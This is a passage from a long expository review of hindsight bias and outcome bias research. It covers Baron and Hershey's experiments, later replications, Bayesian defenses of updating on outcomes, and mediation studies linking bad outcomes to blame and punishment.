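Reversed hindsight bias after a surprise can be explained without causal-model theory. Yopchick and Kim told people who had won a fictional battle and gave them an extra fact about the armies. When the fact favoured the losers, such as their better discipline, people thought that a reader who did not know the outcome would expect the losers to win. SARA can also explain this result, because a fact that favours the losers brings to mind other facts that favour them. According to the 2016 review, the comparison group was told neither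 the outcome nor the extra fact, so the extra fact alone may have caused part of the effect.

The evidence on discredited results is harder to interpret. Bernstein and colleagues' review cites Erdfelder and Buchner's 1998 paper as showing that discrediting the answer eliminates the bias, while Kreis cites the same paper as showing only a partial reduction. Complete elimination would suggest that the answer acts mainly when people try to recall their estimate, as an anchor or cue that they can ignore once it is discredited, whereas any remaining bias would fit a lasting change in knowledge. Blank and colleagues add that the studies in which discrediting worked used fairly artificial trivia questions, which people can answer without a causal story that might persist after the answer is discredited.

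Kreis points out that learning true values can still improve people's estimates four months later, so any hindsight bias this learning causes should last as well. But in a 1988 study cited in the 2016 review, the bias was smaller a week after people learned the answer than immediately afterwards, which suggests that memory of the specific answer also contributes.

### When people have a stake in the result

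People may also want a result to look predictable. Roese and Vohs argue that many find it threatening to believe that chance decides what happens. They cite studies in which people with a stronger need for control or certainty showed more hindsight bias.

Disappointment can increase the bias. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 election for prime minister of Israel, his supporters, more than his opponents, overestimated how likely his defeat had been. Orit Tykocinski, who ran the study, calls this "retroactive pessimism" and explains that a loss hurts less if it was bound to happen. But Mark and Mellor had found nearly the opposite in 1991. Workers who had been laid off called the layoffs less foreseeable than colleagues who kept their jobs did. If nobody could have seen the layoffs coming, those who lost their jobs had no reason to blame themselves for being unprepared.

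The two findings may be compatible because they concern different components of hindsight bias. Tykocinski measured how likely the result had seemed, which is closer to inevitability, while Mark and Mellor asked about foreseeability. A sacked worker could think both that the company was doomed and that he had no way of knowing it. Another explanation, which Roese and Vohs also discuss, is how much control people had over the result. Someone who was in charge would be admitting a mistake by claiming to have seen a defeat coming, whereas a voter would not. This explanation fits the layoffs less well, since workers seldom decide who loses a job, though they may feel they could have prepared.

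Pezzo and Pezzo combine these findings by proposing that hindsight bias depends on how people explain a bad result. People who can easily blame outside causes will see the result as likely all along. People who find no such cause will put it down to chance and show little bias. If their own fault is too obvious to ignore, they may accept that they should have seen the result coming, though they may not admit it to others. This account fits both the voters and the workers, but it could fit almost any other pattern unless researchers establish which explanation each person has reached independently of the bias itself.

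## Outcome bias: judging the decision by its result when the odds are known

Changed memories and causal stories can explain why Alice overestimates the risk of a bypass operation after a patient dies. They explain less well why her colleague Bob, who accepts the 8% figure, still rates the physician lower. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments to test whether people judge as Bob does.

### Why the odds have to be fixed

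Earlier research had not cleanly separated outcome bias from hindsight bias. In 1981, Mitchell and Kalb asked nurses to read about poor work by other nurses, such as leaving a bed rail down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. Readers who learned of a bad result held the nurse more responsible, but they also thought the result had been more likely. They may have been right about the likelihood, since a fall suggests the patient was restless or confused.

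Mitchell and Kalb argued that the change in estimated odds did not explain the change in responsibility, because the two ratings were not significantly correlated among people who had read the same result. Baron and Hershey addressed the issue more directly by telling everyone the odds. They also asked about the quality of the physician's thinking instead of his responsibility, because calling someone responsible may mean only that he should be punished.

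Even when the odds are fixed, learning the result can change how good or bad each outcome seems. Someone who has just read about a death might decide that ten more years with pain would not have been so bad. That would still be a bias, since the death is no evidence about how the patient valued those years, but it would be a different mistake from Bob's. Baron and Hershey checked for it in their second experiment.

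### The medical cases

In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. A rating of 3 meant that the decision was clearly correct and the opposite would have been inexcusable, −3 meant that the decision itself was inexcusable, and 0 meant that the two were equally good. Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs that differed only in the result:

| Decision | Average after success | Average after failure | Difference |
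|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Worthless test for a foot infection | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Choice between two tests, result points to disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
| Choice between two tests, result points to disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

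Success raised the ratings by 0.70 on average. Students rated the successful case higher in 44.3% of the pairs and lower in 9.3%, and gave both cases the same rating in the rest.

The last two rows are especially useful because the decision has a correct rating. A patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B, and the physician can order one of two tests. Test 1 correctly identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B. For Test 2, the figures are 86% and 98%. Surgery for A always works if the patient has A, and surgery for B works for a third of patients who have B. The chances of a cure are

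Test 1: 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 1/3 = 0.593

Test 2: 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.98 × 1/3 = 0.593.

The tests are equally good, so choosing Test 1 deserves a rating of 0. After a success, the students rated the choice close to 0, although few of them are likely to have done the calculation. After a failure, they rated the same choice more than a point lower, as if it had been a mistake.

In the foot infection pair, the physician orders a test too inaccurate to matter and then prescribes an antibiotic whatever the test shows. Whether the antibiotic worked made no difference to the ratings, perhaps because the students were rating the decision to order the test, which did not affect that outcome.

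The second experiment gave 41 students a finer scale, from −30 to 30. Success raised their ratings of surgery by about 5 points when the physician decided and 4 when the patient did. A new case shows how outcome bias compares with an ordinary mistake about the decision. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. A positive X-ray would therefore raise her chance of cancer to

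0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 17%,

which is still too low for treatment, so the physician has no reason to order it. Skipping the X-ray scored −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. Ordering it scored 16.8 and 11.2. The result moved the ratings by about 7 points on average, but the students' preference for the pointless X-ray was worth about 19.

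### The prize not taken

Students may have suspected that a real physician would know more than the story told them. In the third experiment, 40 students rated gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. In one, a 25-year-old man can have $200 or an 80% chance of $300. He has to choose in advance, and he will learn how the gamble turned out even if he takes the $200. These are the average ratings, again from −30 to 30:

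| His choice | The gamble pays $300 | The gamble pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Takes the $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

In the second row, the man ends up with $200 either way, but students rated his decision higher when the gamble he turned down would have lost. Across all the gambles, winning raised the ratings by 9.9 points, and a bad result for the rejected option raised them by 5.0. The effect of winning was about twice as large as the effect in the surgery cases, so suspicion about hidden information is unlikely to be the main cause of the bias.

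### Predicting competence and handing over a choice

People might call a choice a "bad decision" because it ended badly, without thinking any less of the person who made it. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore also asked students to predict the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. They told the students that other hospital staff performed the operations, so a death was no sign of poor surgical skill. Good results still raised predicted competence by 3.4 points. The effect was small, but students whose ratings of the decision depended more on the result also tended to change their predictions more, with a correlation of 0.85.

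In the fifth experiment, 111 students each saw only one result. They imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, and that a red card would win each of them $20. An ordinary deck held 26 red and 26 black cards, and a mystery deck held an unknown mix. The other student drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times. Participants then said how much they would pay, or would have to receive, to let that student make the next two choices.

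For half of the participants, the other student started with the mystery deck. Suppose every mix of red and black is equally likely at first. Drawing a red card raises the chance that the next card from that deck will be red from 1/2 to 2/3, while drawing a black card lowers it to 1/3. Switching to the ordinary deck is therefore a mistake after a win but correct after a loss, so losing was a sign of better judgment here. Yet after the wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose and 1 became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

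Over the whole experiment, however, 67 of the 111 participants didn't change any of their answers. The participants were taking Baron's course on thinking and decision making, which may have made them more wary of rewarding luck than most people are.

### Whether people think results should count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether they should have considered the results. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, yet each had rated successes higher on average, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. In the fourth experiment, 29 of 33 students said the result should not count when rating the decision, and the bias in that experiment comes from those 29 alone.

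The replication by Aiyer and colleagues confirms the bias, but its findings about what people believe are very different. Its 692 participants had to state correctly that 8% of patients die from the operation before they could rate the decision, so inattention to the odds cannot explain the results. When the physician decided, the average rating was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a Cohen's d of 1.10. When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90, a d of 0.77. In the original experiment, the d values for the same cases were 0.53 and 0.21. The comparison is rough because the students in that experiment saw each case with both outcomes, which tends to shrink the effect.

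Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was above 4 in every group, and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after success (d = 0.64), but the margin of error is wide, from 0.21 to 1.08, because the group is so small.

So the 1988 students mostly broke a rule they accepted, while most of the 2023 participants did not accept it. Some of the 2023 participants may have been defending the ratings they had just given. Others may have taken "the outcome" to mean the possible outcomes, which a physician should consider.

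### A safer operation with a worse rating

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of survey answers from 2,058 people in the United States, has the largest sample. Each participant read one version of the bypass case. The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. When the same people rated the same version again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. If the two groups were about equal in size, these differences correspond to d values of roughly 0.6 and 0.5.

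The one other difference between the versions was the risk of death, which was 8% for the operation that succeeded and only 2% for the one that failed. By the earlier calculation, the failed operation offered 0.98 × 15 = 14.7 expected years of life and the successful one offered 13.8. Judged by the odds alone, the failed operation was therefore the better choice, but participants gave it the lower rating.

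This makes the finding stronger evidence that outcome bias exists, but a less useful measure of its size. If people gave the physician some credit for the lower risk, the effect of the outcome alone must be larger than the 0.78 points that Toubia and colleagues found. They may have given very little credit, though, because nobody saw both figures, and 2% and 8% can each seem low on their own. A death from a 2% risk might also look more suspicious than a death from an 8% risk.

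Neither this survey nor the 2023 replication included a group that read the case without a result, so they cannot show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. They also used only the bypass case, so the findings on gambles and card decks still depend on the original experiments.

### What produces the bias

Baron and Hershey mainly suggest that people overextend a sensible rule. After years of treating bad results as clues to bad decisions, people may keep doing so even when they have all the relevant facts. Some students defended their ratings by saying that results indicate how good a decision was. But none of the five experiments varied how much people relied on the rule, so the evidence for this explanation is mostly that it is consistent with the results.

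Baron and Hershey tested a second explanation more directly. A death draws attention to the arguments against surgery, and those arguments may still stand out when the judge tries to imagine not knowing about the death. In the second experiment, students rated the importance of various arguments, such as the risk that an operation might kill a patient who could otherwise live ten more years. When a physician had chosen surgery, students gave more weight to the arguments for it after a success than after a failure. The values they put on the outcomes shifted in the same direction, which is another error that fixing the odds cannot rule out. Neither shift appeared when the patient decided or in the X-ray cases, even though the result also affected how students rated those decisions. In the gambles, the weight of the arguments shifted with the prize the man received but not with the prize he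 turned down. Baron and Hershey could not explain this inconsistent pattern, and they concluded that attention accounts for at most part of the bias.

Regret could explain why the rejected gamble mattered. People may compare what the man got with what he would have got from the other option, and give that comparison too much weight. But regret alone should have moved the ratings equally whichever option he chose. The gamble either beats the $200 by $100 or falls short by $200, so the difference between the options changes by $300 whichever one he takes. Yet the ratings moved by 14.0 points when he took the gamble and by only 5.8 when he took the $200, and the gap ran in the same direction in all four sets of gambles. Evidently, what the man received also affected the ratings, apart from how it compared with the other option.

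A few people seem to treat luck as a personal trait. One student wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". This belief would also give people a reason to let a lucky student choose the next deck of cards, but Baron and Hershey did not test it.

Aiyer and colleagues tested three other explanations and found some support for one. After a success, participants were more likely to think that most people would have made the same decision, and this accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias. The analysis was exploratory, and the causation could run the other way, because people who have just called a decision wrong may conclude that others would have avoided it. They found no sign that the bias came from participants' views on whether outcomes should count or on how responsible the decision maker was. Participants assigned more responsibility after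 success than after failure, the opposite of the team's prediction.

### When the conduct is questionable

The physician in the bypass case made a defensible choice, whereas *No harm, no foul* (Gino, Moore and Bazerman, 2008) examined conduct that was ethically doubtful from the start. In six studies, people judged the same behaviour as less ethical and more blameworthy when it ended badly, even if chance decided the result. They did so even when they had considered the behaviour acceptable before learning the result, which makes it harder to argue that the result merely revealed a fault they would have noticed anyway. A more analytic frame of mind could override the effect.

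The evidence here is less secure than for the medical case. In *Nameless Harmless = Blameless*, Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010) reported similar effects in five laboratory studies and also found that people judge an act more harshly when they can identify the victim. Li and colleagues (2025) repeated one of those studies in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, but their main planned analysis did not reproduce the outcome bias. FORRT's *Nameless+harmless=blameless* entry lists only this replication attempt.

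One failed replication does not refute all eleven studies, and research outside this group of papers offers some support. *Assessing ethical behavior* describes two studies, one with business undergraduates and one with MBA students who worked full-time. In both, an employee's results influenced how ethically participants thought the employee had behaved. In a workplace, though, results may also be reasonable evidence of conduct that the rater hasn't seen.

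### Choosing with the result in mind

If people judge decisions by their results, they may expect to judge their own decisions that way too. Lewis and Simmons argue in *Prospective Outcome Bias* that this expectation influences what people choose. In their first study, participants imagined holding either 60 or 30 of the 100 tickets in a raffle for a $200 gift card and buying ten more tickets for $10. The ten tickets added $20 in expected winnings either way. The winning number was 50, so participants with 60 tickets would have won without the extra ten, and those with 30 lost even with them. The purchase didn't affect the result in either case, but winners rated it 4.59 out of 7 on average, and losers rated it 3.18.

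People who expect to feel this way should be keener to pay for a better chance when they are already likely to win. Lewis and Simmons describe the amount a person will pay as a weighted average of two values, the improvement and the final chance of winning:

willingness to pay = (1 − w) × value of the improvement + w × value of the final chance.

Suppose w is 0.2 and the prize is $10. Raising the chance of winning from 80% to 90% is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $9 = $2.60 to this person, while raising it from 10% to 20% is worth only 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $2 = $1.20. Someone who cared only about the improvement would have a w of 0 and pay $1 for either increase.

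In a laboratory study by Lewis and Simmons, 158 people could improve their chances of winning small prizes by typing "ab" over and over. For a $5 gift card, for example, 110 repetitions would raise the chance either from 3% to 15% or from 85% to 97%. Across all the prizes, the odds that someone would agree to type were 3.45 times as high when the chances were already good. Lewis and Simmons had at first expected people to work harder to improve poor chances.

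Those participants may have wanted to avoid finding out that their effort was wasted, which is more likely when the chances are poor. In a later study, Lewis and Simmons therefore promised to tell everyone whether the typing had made the difference. The preference remained, although the ratio fell to 2.11.

Another possibility is that people are more sensitive to differences between high probabilities. Lewis and Simmons tested this by asking people to price either an improvement in their chance of winning or each chance separately. People offered about 45 cents more to improve a good chance than to improve a poor one by the same amount. When they priced each chance separately, the corresponding difference was only 6 cents, which could be due to random variation. The preference for improving good chances was also strongest among people who expected their feelings about a decision to depend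 most on its result, and absent among people who expected no such effect.

People showed the same tendency in hypothetical decisions with higher stakes. One involved a painful treatment that would cut a patient's risk of death either from 96% to 91% or from 9% to 4%. Across eight such scenarios, the odds that people chose to act were 1.48 times as high when the chances were already favourable. If physicians and patients choose this way, the sickest patients will receive fewer of these treatments, even though treating 100 people would save about five lives at either level of risk.

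## When a result is good evidence about a decision

Baron and Hershey explain outcome bias mainly as people applying a sensible rule too broadly. Bad decisions usually lead to bad results more often than good decisions do, so a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the strength of that evidence.

### One failure and one success

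Suppose 1,000 agents, who could be people or computer programs, each carry out the same task once. Of these, 90% are careful and fail 2% of the time, and 10% are careless and fail 20% of the time. On average, the results will be:

| | Fail | Succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agents | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Careless agents | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All agents | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |

A reviewer who knows only these figures should start with a 10% chance that an agent is careless. If the agent fails, the chance rises to 20/38, or about 53%. If it succeeds, the chance falls to 80/962, or about 8%.

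Bayes' rule gives the same answers in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(result if careless) / P(result if careful).

Before the result is known, the odds of carelessness are 1:9. A failure multiplies them by 0.20/0.02 = 10, which gives 10:9, or a probability of 53%. A success multiplies them by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, so they barely change. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, proposes that courts use it to decide whether an outcome is relevant evidence. An outcome is relevant whenever the ratio differs from 1.

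Failures are more informative than successes here because most agents of both kinds succeed. Baron and Hershey remark that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. With figures like these, investigating failures is a reasonable way to find careless agents quickly, but it will miss most of them because 80 of the 100 careless agents succeed.

Even after a failure, there is a 47% chance that the agent was careful. A second independent failure by the same agent would raise the chance of carelessness to 92%. This is one reason an AI system can learn more from training on many results than from any single result.

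This reasoning can look like a well-known fallacy: careless agents tend to fail, this agent failed, so it was careless. Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that studies of judgment by outcomes had not shown it to be a bias, and Lipshitz accused them in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) of a probabilistic version of that fallacy. The calculation above avoids the fallacy because it also counts the careful agents that fail. If careful agents also failed 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a failure would be no evidence of carelessness.

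### When the record already settles the question

Suppose the reviewer has a complete record proving that the agent was careful. The chance of carelessness is zero before she hears about the failure, and multiplying it by ten leaves it at zero. The agent must be one of the 18 unlucky ones. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) argues that in lawsuits the outcome is a proxy for what the defendant knew, and that it adds nothing once the court can establish that knowledge in other ways.

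Most records are less complete. Suppose 95% of careful agents and 10% of careless ones leave a clean log, and a clean log doesn't otherwise affect the chance of failure. Seeing a clean log lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the agent was careless from 10% to about 1%. A failure then raises it to about 10%, roughly where it started, instead of the 53% it would have reached without the log.

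A result is also irrelevant when everyone knows the odds and the only disagreement is about whether the risk was acceptable. In one of Wittlin's examples, a father who manages his children's money bets half of it on black at roulette. The bet loses slightly more than half the time. The result of the spin doesn't help to show whether the bet was prudent.

Wittlin distinguishes facts from standards. A result can help establish a fact, such as how dangerous a toaster was or what a police officer smelled before searching a car, but it can't establish how much danger a jury should tolerate. Suppose one treatment costs $50,000 and saves 15% of patients, while another costs $1,000,000 and saves 25%. One patient's death does not show which treatment better balances cost against survival.

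### What the actor may have known

People judging a decision seldom have a complete record, and the philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that hindsight bias is often rational. He uses the term for being more confident that the earlier evidence supported something once you know that it is true. Psychologists usually mean an overestimate, so a justified increase in confidence isn't hindsight bias on their definition. The dispute is therefore partly about what the term means. The more substantial question is how much of the increase that psychologists measure is justified.

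One of Hedden's arguments is that results are evidence of what the actor knew. A long-serving railway employee has seen things on a stretch of track that aren't in the case file. If a train derails there, a juror should think it more likely that some of those things were signs of danger. This assumes that evidence usually points towards the truth. Hedden acknowledges that if a demon were planting misleading evidence, the derailment would instead suggest that the employee had seen reassuring signs.

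Sanchirico had made a similar argument about the law, with two steps. First, if a microwave oven explodes, it was probably more dangerous than people would otherwise have thought. Second, if it was dangerous, the manufacturer probably had some idea of the danger. The second step works only if the manufacturer was in a position to know, and the inference is useful only if the manufacturer can't or won't reveal everything it knew.

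Sanchirico also sketches an experiment in which the correct adjustment can be calculated exactly. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black, and another holds 25 red and 75 black. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, shows one ball from it to Group 1 in private, and puts the ball back. Members of Group 1 should be 75% sure that the urn is mostly red if they saw a red ball, and 25% sure if they saw a black one. Group 2 knows only that Group 1 has seen a ball.

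The experimenter then draws a red ball in front of everyone. Group 2 should now be 75% sure that the urn is mostly red, so the chance that Group 1 saw a red ball in private is

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

Before the public draw, Group 2's best estimate of Group 1's confidence was 50%. Afterwards, its best estimate of what that confidence had been is

0.625 × 75% + 0.375 × 25% = 56.25%.

An increase of 6.25 points is therefore correct. If Group 2 raised its estimate by 15 points, the other 8.75 would be error. An experiment that compared Group 2's answers only with its earlier estimate of 50% would count all 15 as bias.

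### What the evidence supported

Hedden's other argument applies even when the judge has all of the actor's evidence, because people can be unsure what that evidence supports. Suppose you have data on a chemical and a rare cancer, and you try to calculate the risk with a regression, a method for estimating how one quantity depends on others. You can't remember which of two versions of a step in the formula is right. One gives a 99.9% chance of cancer after exposure and the other gives 0.1%. You think each is equally likely to be right, so your overall estimate is 50%.

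Then you learn that someone who was exposed got cancer. The 99.9% version is now almost certainly right, and your estimate of the risk that the data supported should rise from 50% to 99.8%. The result changes how you read the data, but you have learned nothing new about what was in it.

But the size of the increase depends on how far apart the two answers were. If the answers had been 55% and 45%, the same news should have raised your estimate from 50% to only 50.5%.

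Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, give a more general version of the argument. If learning that a coin favours heads should make you expect heads, then seeing it land heads should make you more confident that it favours heads. Likewise, if learning that the evidence strongly supported a claim should make you more confident in the claim, then learning that the claim is true should make you more confident that the evidence supported it. This holds because P(A | B) > P(A) and P(B | A) > P(B) both mean that A and B occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated.

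One objection is that an ideally rational person would know exactly what any evidence supports and would have nothing to learn from the result. Hedden doubts this, because even perfect logic may not settle how to weigh a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. He adds that people who fall short of the ideal should still adjust for their uncertainty. That reply seems enough for jurors and hospital reviewers, who are not ideal reasoners.

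### When people are unsure what they thought

Sanchirico defends the use of results only for judging what other people knew. He calls it irrational to use a result when working out what you yourself would have thought without it. The philosopher Kevin Dorst disagrees. Dorst, in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, argues that people rarely know exactly how confident they were, so if they trust their own judgment, the result is a clue to their earlier opinion. His claim can be written as an equation:

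E(X | e) − E(X) = Cov(X, 1_e) / P(e).

Here *e* is the event, and *X* is the probability you gave it earlier, which you are now unsure about. The other symbols mean:

- *E(X)* is your best estimate of X before you learn the result: an average of the values X might have had, weighted by how likely each one is.
- *E(X | e)* is your best estimate of X after you learn that e happened.
- *P(e)* is the probability of e before you learn the result.
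- *1_e* equals 1 if e happens and 0 if it doesn't.
- *Cov(X, 1_e)* is the covariance of X and 1_e, which is positive if events tend to happen more often when you gave them a higher probability.

The equation follows from the definition of covariance, Cov(X, 1_e) = E(X × 1_e) − E(X) × P(e). Since 1_e is zero whenever e doesn't happen, E(X × 1_e) equals P(e) × E(X | e), and dividing by P(e) gives the result. When you learn that e happened, your estimate of your earlier probability should therefore rise if the covariance is positive, which means you think your earlier judgment was at least slightly positively correlated with the truth.

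For example, suppose Carol made ten forecasts, five at 60% and five at 80%, and has forgotten which were which. Three of the events she put at 60% happened, and so did four of those she put at 80%. She remembers these totals but not the individual events. If you ask her about one of the ten without telling her the result, her best guess is that she said 70%. If you tell her that the event happened, it is one of seven, and her best guess becomes

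(3 × 60% + 4 × 80%) / 7 = 71.4%.

The equation gives the same increase. The covariance is 0.50 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.01, and dividing that by 0.70 gives about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

Readers objected in the comments on Dorst's post that the number someone gave is fixed, so later events have no bearing on it. One said that finding out the answers to an exam doesn't entitle you to say you knew them all along. Dorst replied that the number people give may not reflect what they really thought, in which case their later estimate could be closer to the truth.

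That may be so for vague opinions, but memory experiments typically ask people to recall the number they gave. Even then, the result can be fair evidence of what that number was, as it is for Carol. But it should move her estimate only to 71.4%, the true average of her forecasts for the events that happened. In the study of Nixon's trips, people remembered their forecasts for events that happened as higher than they had been. Rational reconstruction alone would not produce that excess, but it could arise if people overrate their own forecasting, and Dorst accepts that people may trust their earlier judgment too much.

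### What the experiments control for

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken defends the psychologists in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024). He argues that they often recognise the inferences Hedden describes and take them into account when they design and interpret their studies, and he concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases. Fischhoff, looking back on his early work, described his contribution as devising tasks that could distinguish hindsight bias from genuine learning.

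In Fischhoff's third experiment, students who had read a passage with an ending guessed what other students had said after reading it without the ending. As Baron and Hershey point out, the other students had no evidence that the guessers lacked. Hedden's argument about what the actor knew therefore doesn't apply.

His argument about what the evidence supported still applies. A student who reads that the British won could reasonably conclude that the passage favoured the British more than she had realised, and that other students probably noticed. But students who had read no ending guessed the others' answers fairly accurately, which suggests that there was little uncertainty for the ending to resolve. Students who had read an ending guessed too high.

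In Baron and Hershey's third experiment, students rated a man's decision to take a roulette gamble lower when he lost. This is a harder case for Hedden because everyone knew the odds and nobody had to work out what the evidence supported. Dorst agrees that people with clear objective probabilities should not adjust them after the fact. Hedden's and Dorst's arguments are about changes in estimated probability, so they do not defend this kind of outcome bias.

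Sanchirico is less satisfied with Baron and Hershey's other experiments. Like them, he thinks participants may have credited the physician with extra knowledge. In the card experiment, participants who didn't understand the probabilities could have assumed that the other student did, and rationally treated winning as a sign of that knowledge. Sanchirico appears to accept the controls in the gambling experiment, but he thinks some participants may have called a decision "good" simply because it turned out well. Kneer and Skoczeń (2021), in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, use side-by-side comparisons to test whether an outcome effect is a distortion instead of assuming it is.

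Fischhoff's use of opposite endings is weaker evidence of irrationality than it may appear. The passage about the Gurkha war cannot have supported all four endings as strongly as the groups who read them thought. But each group believed a different ending, so a rational reader in any group could have shifted their judgment in the same direction as the group did.

False endings also make accuracy a poor test of rationality. Hedden and Dorst assume that evidence tends to point towards what really happened. An experimenter who secretly assigns endings regardless of the truth breaks that connection, so even a sensible reader will be misled. The opposite endings show that the students responded to what they were told, true or not, but they don't show that the students responded too strongly.

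### How large the adjustment should be

We can use the covariance equation to estimate roughly how unsure Fischhoff's students would have had to be for their answers to be rational. Suppose a student trusts her judgment completely, so that she expects events she would give an 80% chance to happen 80% of the time. Reading that the British had won raised the average estimate of their chances from 33.8% to 57.2%. That increase would be justified if, for example, before learning the result she thought the passage was equally likely to support a British chance of victory of about 6% or about 62%.

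The average increase in that experiment was 10.8 points. With four endings, the average starting probability was 25%. A 10.8-point increase from there would be justified if a student thought the right figure was equally likely to be about 9% or about 41%. Someone who knew nothing about Nepal might well be that unsure. But the students gave only a single probability for each ending, so nobody can tell whether they were.

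So a rational person may adjust their views in the same direction as Fischhoff's students, but by less. In the cancer example, the same news justified an increase of 49.8 points in one version and half a point in the other. Hedden concedes that people may adjust their views too much, or for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as protecting their self-esteem. Dorst doesn't defend the size of the effect either.

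The size of the adjustment matters in practice. Hedden worries that attempts to remove hindsight bias from jurors' judgments could make them less accurate. Sanchirico raises the possibility that jurors make too little use of results as evidence of what a defendant knew. An irrational bias that pushes their judgments in the same direction as that evidence could then partly make up for the error, and removing the bias would do harm. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither shows that jurors' current adjustments are about right. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* (Pelled, 2023) describes a debate between legal scholars who think outcomes distort fact-finders' estimates and those who think fact-finders update them properly.

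### What a judge needs to know

Suppose Alice is reviewing the decision to operate on the bypass patient who died. To weigh the death fairly, she needs to know how often patients die after sound decisions, how often they die after unsound ones, and how common unsound decisions are. She also needs to know what the records already establish and whether the physician could have known something they leave out. If the records contain everything relevant that he knew and the risk is clear, the death should not change her verdict. Otherwise, it should count as some evidence about the decision, but she can't tell how much without at least rough figures.

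Alice has to estimate how common unsound decisions are from all operations, including the successful ones. If she has only reviewed deaths, the share of unsound decisions she remembers is the share among failures, which was 53% for the 1,000 agents. A reviewer who started from 53% and then treated the failure as new evidence would arrive at 92%, as if the agent had failed twice. Alice would make a similar mistake if she read an ambiguous note as a sign of carelessness because the patient died, and then counted the death as separate evidence against the physician.

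## How a bad result leads to blame and punishment

So far Alice has only had to decide whether the choice to operate was sound. After a patient dies, a hospital may also ask whether the physician is to blame and whether to punish him. People blame and punish more harshly after a bad result, and psychologists have tried to measure the steps that lead from the result to the harsher judgment. According to the leading proposal, people who learn that harm occurred come to think it was likely, so the person who took the risk seems more negligent, and they blame that person more.

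### The flooded lodgings

In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń report ten experiments with 2,043 people in total. In the first, 169 people read about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She took precautions in previous years, but this year she believes no flood will come and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one version the river stays low, while in the other an unexpected downpour floods the lodgings, injures several workers and kills one worker and his two children.

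The participants, like Alice but unlike Bob, had no figure for the risk. They estimated how likely a flood had been and rated how good Ms. Russel's reasons were for expecting none. They then judged whether she had been aware of a substantial risk, which would make her reckless, and whether she should have been, which would make her negligent. Finally, they answered questions about blame and punishment.

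People who read about the deaths judged Ms. Russel more harshly on every question. The effect was fairly large for blame (d = 0.70) and very large for punishment (d = 1.18). The deaths may not explain the whole difference, because only the harmless ending mentions that the workers were glad of their new kitchens.

### Splitting the effect into paths

To find out how the deaths raised blame, Kneer and Skoczeń used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that runs through some measured step and the part that does not. Suppose a death raises the average blame rating by 1.4 points and the average negligence rating by 2 points. Suppose also that, among people who read the same ending, each extra point of negligence goes with half a point more blame. Then

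1.4 = 2 × 0.5 + 0.4.

Judgments of negligence account for one point of the effect. The remaining 0.4 points are called the direct effect, which means only that none of the measured steps accounts for them.

In the flood experiment, the deaths made Ms. Russel's reasons for expecting no flood look worse, which made her seem more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. Some of the effect went straight from her reasons to blame. Once Kneer and Skoczeń had allowed for these steps, the remaining effect on blame was not statistically significant. Punishment was different. Only about a third of that effect ran through the estimated likelihood of a flood and through negligence, and about two thirds was direct. Slightly simplified, the pattern is:

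```
harm ─► seems to have been likelier ─► agent seems more negligent ─► more blame
  │                                              │
  └──────────────────────────────────────────────┴─────────────► more punishment
```

Kneer and Machery (2019) had already found much of this chain with another story in *No luck for moral luck*. A mother tells her two-year-old son to wait beside the bath while she answers the phone. When she returns five minutes later, he has drowned in one version and is still standing there in the other. Among 566 participants, the drowning raised the estimated chance of an accident from 47% to 59%, and it raised agreement that the mother should have seen a high risk from 5.18 to 5.72 out of 7. It made no significant difference to whether people thought she had known or believed that an accident was likely, so they faulted her for failing to see the danger rather than for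 ignoring it.

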